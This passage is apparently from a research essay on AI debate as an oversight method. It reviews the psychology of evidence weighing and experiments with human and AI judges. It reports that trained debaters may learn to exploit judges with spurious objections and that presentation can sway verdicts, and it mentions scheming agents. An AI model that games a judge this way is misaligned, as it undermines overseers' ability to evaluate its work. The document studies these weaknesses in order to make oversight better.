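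The sketch also requires the paper to pass all n debates. Buhl and colleagues expected judges' random errors to cancel out during training and worried mainly about systematic errors, which Irving also named in 2025 as a weak point of debate. Random errors can cancel out in training because it averages rewards over many debates, but not when a single loss is enough to reject a paper.

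## How well judges combine evidence

However well the debaters narrow a dispute, the judge still has to settle it. In a debate over a summary, the judge has three jobs:

1. Accept the combining rule before the debate starts.
2. Check that Alice's conclusion follows from her entries under that rule.
3. Decide the final claim, without letting it affect their view of the other entries.

For the nine drug trials, the judge agrees that a majority should decide, confirms that six is more than half of nine (which a short program can do), and looks up how many patients the fourth trial's table covers.

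So the judge never has to weigh nine trials in their head. But a judge who hears the whole summary will probably form an overall impression anyway, and somebody still has to decide how much each line of evidence counts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a judge deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly working towards its own goals). Experts may disagree about this even after the debaters have split up the larger question, and a wrong answer would undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether this holds for safety research.

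### Adding and averaging

In 1981, the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. In a typical experiment, people predict a student's grades from a strong predictor, and those who also learn that the student is cheerful make less extreme predictions. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes a broader version, in which adding weak supporting evidence to strong supporting evidence lowers people's belief. This suggests that people average the evidence when they should add it.

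Suppose three strong trials support a drug, each with a weight of 2. Alice then adds six weaker trials that also support the drug, each with a weight of 0.5. The total weight rises from 6 to 9, but the average falls from 2 to 1. A judge who averages would find all nine trials less convincing than the first three, so an honest Alice would do better to leave out true evidence in her favour.

It isn't clear how often people let weak or irrelevant evidence dilute strong evidence. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the grades experiment with 796 people and found no dilution. *The paradox of argument strength* reports two experiments with opposite results. In one, the average rating was 3.75 after people read one strong argument for a railway project, 2.70 after three weak arguments, and 3.47 after all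 four, which looks like averaging. In the other, on a different topic, the arguments added up. *Dilution in legal decision making* found that irrelevant details about a defendant diluted mock jurors' judgments of guilt only when there was little relevant evidence. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that an extra detail could even strengthen a prediction.

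Where the effect does occur, it can be hard to remove. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) found that people who were accountable for their predictions diluted them more than people who weren't. *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits* (Meyvis and Janiszewski, 2002) found dilution in product evaluations even after people had acknowledged that the extra information was irrelevant. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities did reduce dilution in auditors' judgments of fraud risk, according to *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (2017).

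An explicit rule for adding up the evidence avoids all this. But the rule needs a value for each line of evidence, and the judge may rate a line differently when it stands alone. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, people judged the strength of simple visual evidence. They judged strong evidence accurately when it came with irrelevant evidence, but overestimated it when they saw it alone. A debate that examines only one trial also presents it alone. If people overrate single trials in the same way, every entry the judge examines will seem stronger than it is, and so will the total. This is only a possibility, because trials are very different from simple images.

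### When weak support counts against a claim

In 2011, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported that weak evidence for a prediction can make people believe it less. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes how 98 people read a short statement about the 2010 US midterm elections about a month before the vote. For some of them, the statement added that a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race had won a newspaper's endorsement. In two of the team's five experiments, people chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a predicted outcome came true, such as the Republicans winning back the House (Brown University, 2011). People who had seen weak evidence for the outcome were less likely to bet on it.

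*Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reports that, in a similar question about hybrid cars, other people who read only the weak evidence rated it as favourable. Fernbach told Good Morning America that people focus too much on the one piece of evidence in front of them and neglect other facts. He added that all five experiments required quick decisions.

This could be a problem for the winner of a debate, because the final claim is usually small. If Alice shows that one minor trial did count all its patients, a judge who focuses on that trial may come away less convinced that the drug works, even though her summary contains no error.

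Sometimes the reaction is reasonable. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, asked 723 people to judge whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, were longer than 5 inches on average. Two contestants, one who wanted the answer "longer" and one who wanted "shorter", could each show them one stick. Participants had already said which stick they would expect each contestant to show.

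Two thirds of the participants expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence. When these people saw only weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their average rating of that contestant's claim fell to 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other third gave an average rating of 50.1. The first group was right to lower its ratings if the contestant had shown the longest stick. In that case, if the other four sticks were equally likely to be any length between 1 and 6 inches, the chance that all five average more than 5 inches is 1 in 24.

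Alice's summary is different because it lists all her evidence, so a weak entry doesn't mean that she has nothing better. The judge also needs to know why the debate reached a particular entry, because a refutation looks the same whether Bob chose the worst entry or a random one. Suppose Alice lists twenty studies, and the judge thinks that every number of bad ones from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and so expects half of them to be bad. If Bob has read them all and exposes the worst, the judge learns only that at least one is bad, and should still expect half of the other nineteen to be bad. If Bob picked a study at random, as in the rules of Li and colleagues, and it turns out to be bad, the judge should expect two thirds of the others to be bad.

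People may also judge a refutation by where it comes from. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports an experiment in which people's belief in a published finding averaged 73.6 at first. When they learned that another team had failed to replicate it, belief fell by 20.9 points if the failed replication had appeared in the same journal as the original, but by only 8.7 if it had appeared in a lower-ranked one. After they read about the methods and results of both studies, belief fell by a further 10.9 and 14.2 points respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people responded to the details, but the journal's rank had already influenced them. This is a reason to have the judge decide a claim about what a study did rather than whether the study deserves trust.

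### Debates about a hidden story

Most early debate experiments tested whether debaters could show a judge the right parts of something the judge couldn't see, as in the game with handwritten digits. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story, but the judge had not. One debater argued for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong one. Each could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so together they revealed at most about 1.8% of the story in a round.

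The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

The judges' mistakes are more informative about weighing evidence. In a third of them, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither side could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The researchers left out questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences, so the judge had to combine several passages, but these all came from one story and a few were usually enough.

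In 2024, a team at Anthropic ran similar tests with AI models as debaters and judges. Judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimised to be persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate, according to Quanta Magazine. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reported that judges in these tests became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. He also reported that a Google DeepMind team found no such benefit when weaker models judged questions about general or scientific knowledge, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

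### Contested claims and flawed answers

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing how people weigh evidence. The researchers recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, to judge 121 true or false claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked every claim against scientific articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them. The judge therefore had to compare conflicting uses of published research, but only to decide one factual claim at a time.

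| Experiment | Judges | Comparison | With debate | What the judge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 74%, one adviser | 84% | A few passages from one story |
| Anthropic, in Quanta Magazine, 2024 | AI models | 54%, no debate | 76% | A few passages from one story |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | People | 60.0%, one adviser | 70.1% | Cited research on one claim |
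| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People | 48.8%, one adviser | 57.6% | One fact about a little-known technology |

The rows are not directly comparable because the questions and judges differed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debate group also started ten points below the group with one adviser, so some of its gain may be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also found that 60% of judges with mainstream beliefs who started with the right verdict gave it up after a single adviser argued for the wrong one. In debates, where an opponent could answer the adviser arguing for the wrong verdict, only about 13% of those who started out right changed their minds. This supports letting Alice defend the entry that Bob attacks before the judge rules on it.

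The judges were still poor at judging how confident to be. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the debate judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than that. A procedure that relies on people's stated confidence in each line of evidence would need better scores than these.

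Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one question improves people's answers to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in that study. When they combined several judges' answers by weighted vote, accuracy rose by 19.5 points, from 45.8% to 65.3%, compared with 16.3 points for individual judges, so voting added little to the gain from debate. For AI judges, no method of combining answers produced a significant gain, even with more judges. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

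The way debaters present evidence can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. When the researchers changed how one side argued, verdicts moved towards that side whether or not it had accused the right person, although the evidence in the story stayed the same. The researchers selected debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. The judges had to combine clues, but all the clues came from one short story.

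On programming and logic problems, where one refutation can be enough, Elasky and colleagues found that critics who helped an AI judge did so mainly by getting it to reject wrong answers. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. In training, however, Kenton and colleagues found that adding a round in which Alice could reply made up for a weaker judge.

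But a critic can also learn to win with spurious objections, as critics did in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that Kenton and colleagues describe. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. They limited criticisms to 150 words, but a critic may need more than that to explain a real flaw, perhaps especially one in how several lines of evidence fit together.

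### Tests that require combination

A judge who has a complete summary of the evidence may still not follow it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges assessed claims with conflicting evidence. They listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict, which could be that the evidence conflicted. They often ruled for one side anyway, and in most of those cases the judge's own list included evidence for the other side. The share was lower for two open-weight models, at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. The judges themselves decided which items counted as opposing evidence, so they may have misclassified some. Even so, this is a good reason to have a program apply the combining rule to the list instead of asking the judge for an overall verdict.

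No published debate experiment seems to have required the judge to combine findings from many documents. None of the debates described above involved a forecast or a systematic review, which would both require this kind of weighing. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that judges can decide a narrow claim after hearing both sides, but almost none that a debate over one entry leads them to the right conclusion about a long summary.

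In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with language models. They trained small Llama models, starting with one of a billion parameters, on the same kind of reading questions that Michael and colleagues had used. Larger AI models judged each final claim by majority vote over several verdicts. Guan and Hou trained Bob to make his probabilities accurate and rewarded Alice for choosing parts he had misjudged.

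The training didn't work. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice hardly changed her behaviour. In one debate the paper reproduces, her parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob rated nearly everything close to 50%, even though he could read the story. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds.

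Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a gap between what the theory rewards and what models can learn by trial and error, and they say scale alone doesn't explain it. But they also list the small models, short debates and unreliable verdicts as limits of their experiment. If Alice can't break a claim into relevant parts, the experiment can't show whether the rules would make her honest. The experiment also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.
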